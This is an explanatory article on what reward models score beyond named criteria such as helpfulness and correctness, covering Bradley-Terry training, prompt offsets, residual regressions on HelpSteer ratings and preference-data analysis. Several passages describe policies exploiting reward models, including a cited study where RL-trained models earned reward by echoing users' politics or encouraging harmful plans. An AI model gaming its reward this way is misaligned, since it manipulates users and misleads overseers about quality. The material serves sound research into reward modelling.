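# What a reward model tracks when named criteria do not explain its scores

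## What a reward model computes and what counts as unexplained

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which developers treat as an estimate of how much people would like the response. Training a chat assistant involves grading far more responses than people could read, so developers collect a sample of judgments from people (or from another AI), fit a reward model to it, and use the model to grade the rest.

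Developers can usually list the criteria they want a reward model's score to reflect, such as helpfulness, factual correctness and harmlessness. The score also varies for reasons they didn't list. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the frequent goblin metaphors in the company's models to a reward signal that gave higher scores to outputs with creature words. How large the unlisted part is, and whether it does any harm, depends on which quantity one starts with and what one subtracts from it.

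### From preference pairs to a score

The usual raw material is the preference pair: two responses to the same prompt, with a mark against the one an annotator prefers. Getting from many such choices to a score takes an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The standard assumption, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in detail, is the Bradley-Terry model. Under it, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

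P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73 percent, and a lead of three points gives about 95 percent. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over all pairs. This loss is about 0.05 when the chosen response leads by three points and about 3.05 when it trails by three.

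A reward model is a language model with a different final step. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design. An ordinary language model converts the activations of its last layer into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). A reward model instead multiplies the activation vector h at the final token of the response by a learned weight vector w, which gives the score r = h · w. Engineers call this last part the scalar head. The score combines whatever the network has encoded about accuracy, tone or layout into one number, without showing how much each contributed.

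Huo and colleagues give an example in which a public reward model scored two answers to the question of what mitochondria do. One correctly called them the powerhouses of the cell and scored 1.23, while a much longer one wrongly described them as making proteins and scored −0.92. The gap of 2.15 corresponds, under the Bradley-Terry formula, to a 90 percent chance that a person prefers the short answer. The short answer was both more accurate and more concise, so we cannot tell from the two scores alone which quality caused the gap.

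Since the formula uses only the gaps between scores, preference pairs also leave part of the score undetermined. Adding ten points to every response to one prompt, and nothing to the responses to another, would not change any predicted choice. The amount shared by all responses to a prompt is the prompt offset. Because of it, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn in *HelpSteer2* that a response with a reward of 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with a reward of 2 on another. The raw numbers can look arbitrary. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on pairs. Its scores on a standard test ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse.

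### Two ways to use the score

The simpler use is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. This doesn't change the language model's weights, but the selected responses follow a different distribution from its ordinary output. Researchers measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, computed it as log n − (n − 1)/n; *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives the same expression as an upper bound. The expression grows slowly with n, from about 6 for a thousand samples to only about 10 for 60,000.

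In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the developer changes the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process can carry the policy far from the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty:

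average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference policy is the model as it stood before this stage of training, and β sets how much the departure costs. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution to this problem, a result that they credit to earlier work:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response y by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and divides by Z(x), a constant that makes the probabilities for the prompt x add up to one. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore reweights responses the reference policy could already produce. It depends on the size of the gaps between scores, whereas best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

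The prompt offset has no effect on either procedure. In best-of-n, it shifts every candidate's score equally. In the formula above, it multiplies every term for a prompt by the same factor, which Z(x) divides out. The offset matters when a developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps the best-scoring ones, for example to build a training set. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this by keeping the top 30 percent of a pool, with and without first subtracting each prompt's typical score. The subtraction left every within-prompt ranking intact, but for all six reward models in the main comparison it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of those models had been trained only on preference pairs, which do not constrain the offset, yet their offsets still carried useful information.

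### Named criteria: the HelpSteer ratings

To say how much of a score the intended qualities explain, someone has to rate those qualities separately. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, built a widely used scheme for this. They objected that existing preference data did not specify what made one response better than another, so that a model could learn accidents of the data, such as a liking for length. About 200 annotators in the United States rated some 37,000 responses, each on its own and not against a rival, from 0 to 4 on five scales:

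- Helpfulness: how far the response as a whole gives the user what they were looking for.
- Correctness: whether it is free of errors and covers everything the prompt asked for.
- Coherence: whether it is clear, consistent and free of repetition.
- Complexity: how sophisticated its language is, from text that a child could follow to text that takes an expert to write.
- Verbosity: how wordy it is, given what the prompt called for.

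On the five rating scales, a 4 for correctness is better than a 0, but a 4 for complexity or verbosity only means that the response is very complex or verbose. Helpfulness is an overall judgment that overlaps heavily with the narrower ratings. In the successor dataset, HelpSteer2, its correlation with correctness is 0.94. None of the five measures harmlessness, so they may well fail to explain why a reward model gives dangerous answers lower scores. Wang and colleagues describe the list as not exhaustive.

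A developer who has ratings can build a reward directly from them. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict all five ratings and then combined three of the predictions into one score: 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. They chose the weights that best separated good from bad responses on the prompts of RewardBench, a public test for reward models, and complexity and verbosity received no weight. The predicted ratings fully explain a score built this way, although the predictions can be wrong. A reward model trained on preference pairs has no explicit weights for such criteria, so one has to estimate them afterwards.

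### Defining the residual

Write c₁ to c₅ for the five ratings of a response y to a prompt x. Any reward score then splits into three parts:

r(x, y) = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + w₄c₄ + w₅c₅ + b(x) + e(x, y)

The weighted sum is the part that the named criteria explain, b(x) is the prompt offset, and e(x, y) is the residual. The analyst chooses the weights and offsets that minimize the sum of squared residuals over a fixed set of prompts and responses, called the audit distribution. On that set, the residual has no linear relationship with any of the five ratings.

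Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of decomposition in *Reward Bias Substitution*, with surface features such as length in place of quality ratings. They point out that the weights depend on the reward model, the list of features and the audit distribution together, so changing the responses changes both the weights and the residual. Using a weighted sum also limits which preferences the decomposition can capture. If a reward model favours detail in answers to open questions and penalizes it in answers to yes-or-no questions, a single weight on verbosity will miss the pattern, and the residual will include a preference about a named criterion.

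The annotators' guide for HelpSteer2-Preference includes two correct explanations of photosynthesis. One sets out the stages in a numbered list, with bullet points on low and high light. The other gives similar information in three plain paragraphs. Suppose, with invented figures, that annotators give both answers 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 for complexity and verbosity, and that a reward model scores the list at 8.5 and the paragraphs at 7.5. With the HelpSteer2 weights, the criteria contribute 2.6 + 3.2 + 1.8 = 7.6 points to each answer. The prompt offset is also the same for both, so the whole one-point gap is a difference in residuals.

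A one-point advantage is enough for best-of-n to pick the list every time when these are the two candidates. In reinforcement learning with β = 0.5, the solution above multiplies the odds of the list against the paragraphs by e², or about 7.4, so a policy that wrote the two equally often before training would write the list 88 percent of the time afterward. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Actual training runs stop well short of such extremes, but they still shift the policy toward the list, and none of that shift comes from a quality that the five scales record.

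### What a residual can contain

The extra point is not necessarily a mistake. Numbered stages may well help a student follow photosynthesis, in which case the residual reflects real quality that nobody had named. The HelpSteer2-Preference guide also treats formatting as part of quality. It instructs annotators to rank responses by instruction following, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity, although formatting has no scale of its own among the five ratings. The guide's sample verdict on the photosynthesis pair rates the list slightly better for its style and formatting and for some additional facts.

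Those additional facts also suggest that a named criterion may be affecting the score in ways the ratings don't capture. Five-point scales are coarse, so two answers can both earn a 4 for correctness even though one is somewhat more complete. Some scales are also unreliable. In HelpSteer2, even after extensive filtering, agreement between annotators (on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness but only 0.43 for coherence and for complexity. When ratings are that noisy, a regression tends to underestimate how much the reward model responds to coherence, and the rest of that response ends up in the unexplained residual.

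The reward model may instead reward list markers whether or not they help the reader. The list format would then be a spurious feature, one that raises the score but does not improve the response when everything else is held fixed. Lamparth and colleagues formally define a feature as spurious if, given the prompt and all the other features, the expected true quality of the response does not depend on it. Whether a feature meets this definition depends on the audit distribution. The definition is also conservative about which features count as spurious. Length often accompanies useful content, so it may count as relevant even where a reward model rewards padding.

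The remainder is noise. A given reward model returns essentially the same score each time it is run on the same text, so this noise comes from accidents of training: mislabelled pairs, the order of the data, and the random starting weights. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained one of their small reward models under the same configuration and found that two copies ordered 15 to 19 percent of pairs of responses to the same prompt differently. A preference that disappears on retraining is weak evidence of what people wanted, though a policy trained against that copy could still exploit it.

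### Human labels have a residual too

Annotators also make choices that their own ratings do not explain. Even for overall helpfulness, the four narrower HelpSteer ratings account for only 73 percent of the variance. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had annotators rate two responses and then choose between them. Where both had the same helpfulness rating, the pooled choices still favoured one response in 45.5 percent of cases. That figure somewhat overstates how much the ratings leave unexplained, because the two responses could differ on the other four scales. The form also had no option for a tie, and three annotators choosing at random would all agree a quarter of the time. In addition, the guide told annotators to prefer the shorter answer when all else was equal, which builds a preference for shorter answers into the labels.

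A reward model that learns from such choices can accurately reproduce their residual. If annotators prefer numbered stages, the model's extra point for the list reflects that preference, and any problem lies with the annotators or their instructions. If annotators split evenly over formatting and the model still adds a point for lists, the preference came from somewhere else in training. The model's scores look the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires ratings, human choices and reward scores for the same responses. The two HelpSteer2 datasets supply the ratings and choices, and anyone can get the scores by running an open reward model on the responses.

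## How much of the score the named criteria explain

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used open reward models to score the HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 responses, each of which has five human ratings. The ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in scores from each of the six models they analysed most closely. Part of the remaining variation is prompt offset or noise, not hidden preference.

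### Measuring the explained share

The analyst regresses the reward scores on the ratings as before, but leaves the prompt offsets in the residual, and checks how much of the variance the ratings remove:

R² = 1 − (variance of the residuals) / (variance of the scores)

An R² of 0.4 means that the ratings account for 40 percent of the variance and leave 60 percent in the residual.

R² combines variation among the responses to one prompt with variation in the average score from prompt to prompt. For example, a reward model might give two answers to a chemistry question 6 and 8 points, and two answers to a request for a poem 1 and 3 points. In each pair, annotators rate the weaker answer 3 and the stronger one 4. The prompt averages are 7 and 2, each 2.5 points from the overall average, so the between-prompt variance is 2.5² = 6.25. Each answer is one point from its prompt's average, so the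 within-prompt variance is 1. The ratings predict exactly which answer to each prompt scores higher and by how much, but R² is 1/7.25, or 0.14, because they don't explain the five-point difference between the prompt averages.

It is therefore more informative to measure separately how much of the within-prompt variance and how much of the between-prompt variance the ratings explain. The between-prompt share of the total variance, 6.25/7.25 = 0.86 in this example, shows how much weight each part has. When each prompt has only a few responses, chance differences among them affect the prompt averages and inflate this share. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate it with an intraclass correlation, which corrects for this inflation and can come out slightly negative when the true share is near zero.

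### Six reward models and five ratings

The six models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and three learned from preference pairs and three from ratings. On HelpSteer2's 519 validation prompts, the five ratings explained 31 to 42 percent of the within-prompt variance in scores across the six models, but only 6 to 33 percent of the between-prompt variance. On 378 prompts from the older HelpSteer, with four responses each, they explained 23 to 46 percent within prompts and 20 to 46 percent between them. The two highest within-prompt figures on HelpSteer, 46 and 43 percent, belong to the two models whose developers are known to have trained them on HelpSteer. For a model not trained on it, a within-prompt figure closer to a quarter seems typical on that dataset.

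For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a model trained on preference pairs, 53 percent of the score variance on HelpSteer2 lay between prompts. The ratings on the named criteria explained 12 percent of that variance and 39 percent of the variance between answers to the same prompt, or about 25 percent of the total (0.53 × 0.12 + 0.47 × 0.39). The total therefore understates how well the named criteria explain score differences between answers to the same prompt. After the ratings were subtracted, 62 percent of the remaining variance lay between prompts, up from 53 percent.

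Human ratings have much less of this between-prompt variation. On HelpSteer2, the share was 0.34 to 0.64 for the six models and −0.01, effectively zero, for human helpfulness ratings. On HelpSteer, it was 0.45 to 0.65 for eighteen reward models and language-model judges, compared with 0.26 for people. The two datasets differ in where the responses came from, who rated them and how the ratings were made, so it isn't clear why people's ratings varied by prompt in one and not in the other.

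One human rating in HelpSteer2, complexity, does vary strongly by prompt. Its between-prompt share is 0.63, presumably because any model will answer a question about tax law in technical language. This variation does not explain the reward models' behaviour. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the complexity and verbosity ratings from the scores, the scores' between-prompt share moved by at most 0.02.

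Four learning methods that used no ratings explained only 7 to 35 percent of the reward variance on prompts held out from training. The methods ranged from a simple linear one to a small neural network, and their inputs were a set of text features and a sentence embedding (a list of numbers that summarizes a text's content). On HelpSteer, subtracting the effect of length removed at most 12 percent of the within-prompt variance. These results suggest that a short list of obvious text features won't account for most of the score. The residual could still contain simple patterns, since a general-purpose embedding may discard the features of form that a reward model responds to.

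The researchers predicted each prompt's average reward from the activations of an ordinary language model. For the three models trained on pairs, the fit was 0.69 to 0.79 on the prompts used for fitting, but only 0.11 to 0.40 on new prompts.

A reward model can also encode a criterion well but barely use it in the score, so good performance on a probe does not imply a high R². A probe is a small classifier trained to read a criterion from the model's activations. Huo and colleagues trained probes on the final activation vector h while keeping the reward model fixed. For the model in the mitochondria example, the probe told correct from incorrect responses 74.5 percent of the time, so h contains information about correctness. But the score is h · w, a projection onto one direction, and information at right angles to w has no effect on it.

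### Why preference pairs leave the prompt offset free

Preference pairs don't determine the prompt offset, which helps explain the large between-prompt share. If r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), then c(x) cancels from the gap between any two responses to one prompt, so r and r′ have the same Bradley-Terry loss. Adding more pairs doesn't determine the offset, because each new pair also compares two responses to one prompt. In the chemistry and poetry example, subtracting 5 from both chemistry scores wouldn't change any predicted preference, but it would lower the between-prompt share from 0.86 to 0 and raise R² from 0.14 to 1.

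Training on ratings does constrain the offset. If h is the human rating, the usual loss is the squared error (r − h)². Averaged over the responses to one prompt, it splits into two terms:

average of (r − h)² = (variance of r − h within the prompt) + (mean of r − mean of h)²

The last term is zero only when the prompt's average reward equals its average rating, so training moves the offset toward the level of the annotators' ratings.

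Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on HelpSteer2 data, using either ratings or the Bradley-Terry loss, at two sizes and with five random seeds per size. On HelpSteer, the ten models trained on ratings had between-prompt shares of 0.42 to 0.48, and the ten trained with the Bradley-Terry loss had shares of 0.56 to 0.81. As the algebra would suggest, the offset was larger and varied more between runs when trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, which does not constrain it.

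The offset also cancels when a developer compares the average scores of two policies on identical prompts, but not when the developer applies one score threshold to all prompts. In one test, the researchers chose the threshold that kept 30 percent of responses in one half of HelpSteer and applied it to HelpSteer2. For five of the six models, it kept 46 to 60 percent of HelpSteer2 responses.

In the filtering experiment described earlier, removing the offset lowered the helpfulness of the selected responses. The raw scores were higher for prompts whose candidate answers were good overall, and removing the offset discarded that information. For each prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated twelve reference responses with two small language models and subtracted the average score of those responses from every candidate's score. This replaced 23 to 50 percent of the selected responses.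 The new responses had average helpfulness ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for the ones they replaced.

The result mostly held on two other tasks. On a test of whether responses obey explicit instructions, the subtraction lowered the pass rate of the selected responses for all six models, by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, it lowered the selected summaries' coverage of key content for five of the six models, though chance could explain, or nearly explain, two of those five drops.

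A further experiment shows that a model can rank responses well within prompts without learning a useful offset. It compared one version of a model trained on full ratings with another trained without the prompt-average term in the loss. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version without the term ordered slightly more pairs correctly, 76.1 percent against 75.3. But the top 30 percent of responses by its scores had an average helpfulness rating 0.12 points lower than the other version's top 30 percent.

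However, not all of the offset is useful. When the researchers replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", the scores still clustered by original prompt. Much of the clustering must therefore come from the kind of text that a prompt elicits. But the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating on HelpSteer mostly disappeared, falling from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. It is also unclear whether better filtering leads to better models. In a preliminary test, policies trained on data selected by raw scores performed about as well as those trained on data selected by adjusted scores.

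### Reward that ignores the prompt

When a policy is optimized, the offset cancels and only the score gaps between responses to the same prompt matter. Part of such a gap may depend on the two responses but hardly at all on the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, call this part the prompt-free reward. They took pairs of responses from a public reward model's training data, replaced each pair's prompt with others from the same data, and found that the gaps stayed centred near their original values. This can happen because a pair of responses usually appears in the training data with just one prompt, so a model can reduce its loss by learning which response looks better in general.

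To separate the two parts, Mao and colleagues write the gap as a prompt-free gap plus a prompt-related gap. They choose the prompt-free gap g so that, once it is gone, neither response has an advantage on average across prompts:

average over prompts of σ(gap under that prompt − g) = 1/2

The left side falls steadily as g rises, so a simple search finds the right value of g. The average gives more weight to prompts that were more likely to have produced the two responses. Suppose response A leads B by 3 points under the original prompt and by 2 and 1 points under two others, all equally weighted. Then g = 2, because subtracting 2 from each lead leaves gaps of 1, 0 and −1, which balance out. Two points of the original 3-point lead are therefore prompt-free, and one depends on the prompt.

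Mao and colleagues tested the method on data where people preferred the longer response in 80 percent of pairs. During ordinary training, the prompt-free gap grew quickly in favour of longer responses, including in the 20 percent of pairs where people preferred the shorter one. When the researchers postponed training on pairs with large prompt-free gaps, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6 to 55.8 percent. With ordinary preference data and a larger model, the method raised accuracy from 72 to 82 percent.

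The prompt-swapping result is compatible with the HelpSteer2 evidence, although the two seem to conflict. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also attached responses to the wrong prompts, and the scores fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the model. All six models scored a response higher with its own prompt than with any of four random prompts at least 88 percent of the time. The scores clearly depend on whether a response answers the question. But changing the question makes both responses to it irrelevant, so both scores drop, and the drop largely cancels out in the gap between them.

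The score gaps that remain under a wrong prompt are a poor guide to quality. On HelpSteer, when responses had their own prompts, an answer rated one standard deviation more helpful than its rival scored 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations higher. With random prompts, the difference was between −0.22 and 0.26, and three models tended to score the more helpful answer lower.

Prompt-free reward differs from the residual. It can include reward for a named criterion such as coherence, since clear prose may earn points under any prompt. A reward model might also favour numbered lists only for how-to questions, and that preference would belong to the residual even though it depends on the prompt. The split also assumes that the two parts add up to the full reward. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this may not suit every reward model, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score on its own.

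### The same regression in three settings

R² also depends on which responses the analyst has. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained eleven language models with reinforcement learning in three simulated settings. One language model supplied the reward by predicting how satisfied a user would be. Another rated how far each response exploited the user, by echoing the user's politics or encouraging a harmful plan such as taking up smoking. The researchers regressed the reward on this rating alone, using about 15,600 responses to users who wanted agreement or encouragement.

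| Setting | R² from the exploitation rating | R² with text features added |
|---|---|---|
| Political questions | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Advice on a risky action | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Therapy chat | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The text features were simple, such as cautious phrases, refusals, referrals to a professional and the number of questions. Caution lowered the reward in all three settings. Asking the user questions raised it in both advice settings, so a response could gain reward without encouraging harm.

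It is tempting to read the 0.05 as evidence that encouraging harmful behaviour earned little in the therapy setting. Eshuijs and colleagues warn against this. The policies may simply have written safer responses there, which would leave the rating little room to vary. For one criterion c with weight w and residual e,

R² = w² × Var(c) / (w² × Var(c) + Var(e))

With w = 1 and Var(e) = 1, a criterion with a variance of 2 has an R² of 0.67, while one with a variance of 0.05 has an R² of about 0.05. The weight is the same in both cases, so a policy that later learned to vary c would gain the same amount for the same increase in c.

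A high R² can still leave a large residual. The named criterion explained most of the variance in reward for political questions, but the unexplained part had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, compared with about 0.9 in the therapy setting. The residual was larger for politics because the rewards varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.73 points against 0.91 for therapy.

### Why the raw residual is too large

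Some of what a regression leaves unexplained comes from errors in the ratings. The reliability of a rating is the fraction of its variance that reflects real differences in the quality rated, with rater error making up the rest. If the error is unrelated both to that quality and to the reward, it adds variance to the rating without making it any better at predicting the reward. With one predictor, the observed R² is then the true R² multiplied by the reliability, so

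true R² = observed R² / reliability

On HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings alone explained 36 percent of the variance in the scores of URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, one of the six models (R² = 0.36). Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the reliability of those ratings at 0.71 to 0.73, depending on the part of the dataset. Correcting for unreliability with a value of 0.72 raises R² to 0.36/0.72 = 0.50 and reduces the unexplained share of the variance from 64 to 50 percent.

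This correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimate. HelpSteer had one annotator per response, so nobody can calculate reliability directly from its ratings. The researchers instead use reliability values from HelpSteer2, which range from 0.48 to 0.83. ArmoRM has an observed R² of 0.40 on HelpSteer, so its true R² would be 0.83 at the lowest reliability and 0.48 at the highest.

Simple division no longer works when the regression uses five ratings at once. A single HelpSteer2 annotator's reliability is about 0.63 for correctness, 0.26 for coherence and 0.31 for complexity. If a reward model responds to coherence, the regression may attribute some of that effect to correctness, because the two ratings are correlated and correctness is less noisy. The estimate of how much the ratings explain in total is still too low, but the individual weights can be too high or too low.

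A weighted sum also misses curvature and interactions, as in the earlier example of a preference for detail that depends on the question. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) allows for both by predicting a language model judge's overall verdict from its ratings on several criteria, the squares of those ratings, and the product of each pair. Even with these extra terms, R² ranged from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. Disagreement among human annotators can't explain the low values, since the judge gave both the ratings and the verdict. But extra terms can never worsen the fit on the data used to estimate them, and five criteria produce fifteen of them. Some of the improvement may therefore be chance, which the analyst can check by testing the larger formula on new responses.

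Retraining noise can be estimated similarly. As noted earlier, copies of a small reward model trained under the same configuration ordered 15 to 19 percent of pairs differently. If the score gaps are roughly normally distributed, that much disagreement implies a correlation of about 0.83 to 0.89 between the gaps of two copies, so about 11 to 17 percent of the variance in within-prompt gaps would be specific to one copy.

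For a rough estimate on HelpSteer2, we can divide the within-prompt range of 0.31 to 0.42 by a reliability of 0.72, which gives 0.43 to 0.58. If retraining noise accounts for another 11 to 17 percent, between a quarter and a little under half of the within-prompt variance remains unexplained. This estimate treats five ratings as one, and its noise figure comes from much smaller models, so the true share could easily lie outside that range.

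The regression can also overstate how much of the score the named criteria explain. Annotators who like numbered lists may rate responses with lists as more helpful. The regression then attributes the reward model's preference for lists to helpfulness, even though lists are not a named criterion. Correcting for random error in the ratings doesn't remove this error, because a preference that annotators share is not random.

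## Where unnamed preferences come from: annotators, candidate answers and the base model

A regression on named criteria measures how much of a reward model's score those criteria leave unexplained, but not where the rest comes from. A reward model trained on preference pairs can pick up an unnamed preference from the annotators, from the method used to generate the responses they compared, or from the language model whose weights it started with. The remedy depends on the source. Better instructions for annotators, for example, won't remove a preference that was already in the starting weights.

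### A method for describing preference data

Most studies of preference data measure features chosen in advance, such as length or politeness. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) instead extracts the features from the data. It distinguishes measurable preferences, the ways the two responses in a pair differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict the annotators' choices. Finding the measurable preferences requires no labels.

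The method first uses a general-purpose model from OpenAI to convert each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers. It then subtracts response B's embedding from response A's to get a vector d that captures how the two differ. A person can't read much from d directly, because an embedding spreads each concept over many numbers.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites d in more readable terms. It is a small network with an encoder, which turns d into a list of feature values z and sets most of them to zero, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild d from z. Leaving out constant terms:

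z = keep-strongest(W₁d)  and  d̂ = W₂z

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ to minimize the squared distance between d and its reconstruction d̂. Because only a few features can be active for each pair, the error is lowest when each feature represents a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as bullet points in one response and prose in the other. Movva and colleagues use 32 features per dataset, with an average of 4 active per pair. A feature's value is positive when A has more of it and negative when B does. Autoencoders trained on a language model's internal activations often have tens of thousands of features, but adding more features here mostly produced duplicates.

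GPT-5 then describes each feature. It reads five pairs of responses in which the feature is especially strong and writes a short description of what separates the responses. It does this five times with different pairs. To check each description, a smaller model reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits it better (+1 for A, −1 for B, 0 for neither). The description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. The researchers keep the description with the highest fidelity, but discard the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested.

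This threshold is fairly low. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, so a description can pass while missing most of what activates the feature. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values.

The last step is a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

ℓ is the difference in word count, so β measures how well the feature predicts the choice after controlling for length. To make β easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into a change in win rate, which is A's predicted chance of winning when A has more of the feature minus its chance when B has more. In otherwise even pairs, a change of +20 points means the response with more of the feature wins about 60 percent of the time.

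### How much the 32 features capture

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems. They measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random pair that A won above a random pair that B won, which is 0.5 by chance. The sparse features reached an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. The researchers calculated that the features achieve on average 67 percent of the reward model's gain over chance, though dividing the two average gains gives 65 percent. In an earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, five to ten concepts accounted for much of what embeddings could predict in six datasets.

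Disagreement among annotators can't fully explain the missing third, because it also limits the fine-tuned reward model and helps explain why its AUC is only 0.766. The 32 features achieve 84 percent of the gain from a regression on the full embedding differences, which implies that the regression achieves about four-fifths of the reward model's gain (0.67/0.84 = 0.80). So roughly 13 of the missing 33 percentage points come from information that is in the embeddings but not in the 32 features. A weighted sum of embedding differences can't capture the other 20, which could include details of form that the embedding discards, or preferences that depend on the prompt. Adding the prompt to the embedding did not consistently help, but that doesn't rule out prompt-dependent preferences, because a general-purpose embedding may represent the fit between a question and an answer poorly.

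The missing third is also not the same as the residual. Some of the 32 features match criteria a developer would name, such as staying on topic, and the part they miss may include ordinary factual accuracy.

The features correspond to reasons that people give. In one dataset, some annotators explained their choices in writing. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features active in the same pairs, and 60.4 percent of the explanations matched at least one feature. When the researchers substituted four random inactive features, 33.3 percent still matched, so a good part of the agreement comes from feature descriptions broad enough to fit many explanations.

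### What annotators reward without being asked

The table shows some of the expressed preferences that Movva and colleagues found. LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is a website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote. HH-RLHF contains judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. For PRISM and Community Alignment, people from several countries talked with language models and rated the responses. The Reddit data uses upvotes.

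| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Markdown headings, lists or bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
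| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

The penalty for refusals on LMArena applied even to responses that were right to refuse. When the researchers read the pairs with the strongest values, they found correct refusals of toxic requests, often paired with responses that produced unsafe content. Users overwhelmingly voted for the unsafe responses, so the penalty can't be explained solely as a reasonable objection to chatbots that turn down harmless requests.

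Preferences also conflict between datasets. Flippant jokes raise the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it on HH-RLHF. Developers often combine such datasets, and the resulting reward model learns some average of preferences that no single group of annotators holds. Annotators within one dataset disagree too. In Community Alignment, responses in paragraphs do much worse overall than responses in bullet points, but an estimated 18 percent of annotators prefer paragraphs. A model that gives each response a single score can't match both groups' preferences.

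All these coefficients are correlational. Each regression adjusts for length and, in most cases, nothing else, so a feature's coefficient also includes the effects of whatever accompanies it. The 19 points associated with Markdown could partly reflect better-organized content or stronger chatbots' greater use of Markdown. Movva and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the annotators' choices.

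Movva and colleagues did test one feature by intervention, using *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to RewardBench. Most of its questions ask a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent. A reward model trained on the original LMArena votes scored 8.9 percent on the safety questions. Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values of the refusal feature and trained the model again. Its safety score rose to 46.2 percent, with no significant change in its other abilities. The experiment shows that the reward model learned from those votes to penalize refusals, but it doesn't establish why users voted as they did.

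### What the candidate answers allow a model to learn

Annotators can only choose between the responses in front of them. Suppose that a reward is a weighted sum of features, and p is the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's actual choice. For one pair, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the weight on feature j is then

−(1 − p) × (fⱼ(chosen) − fⱼ(rejected))

If the two responses in every pair have the same amount of a feature, the gradient on the feature's weight is always zero, so the weight never changes. In a real network, features share weights, so training on other features can still shift this one. But the data contains no information about which direction would be right.

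PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the differences between candidate responses depend on how the responses are generated. Both projects told participants to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its responses from 21 language models, and Movva and colleagues found that they differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with topics such as abortion. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses to each prompt under an instruction to express diverse values. These responses were fairly uniform in style but differed in content. For example, one might offer practical steps and another advice about mindset.

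The way candidate answers are generated can also create a misleading preference. Community Alignment shows a 34-point penalty for sustainability, probably because the annotators were penalizing a digression. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts. Hostility to environmental concerns is a less likely explanation, since 75 percent of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these pairs could still apply the penalty to questions about sustainability.

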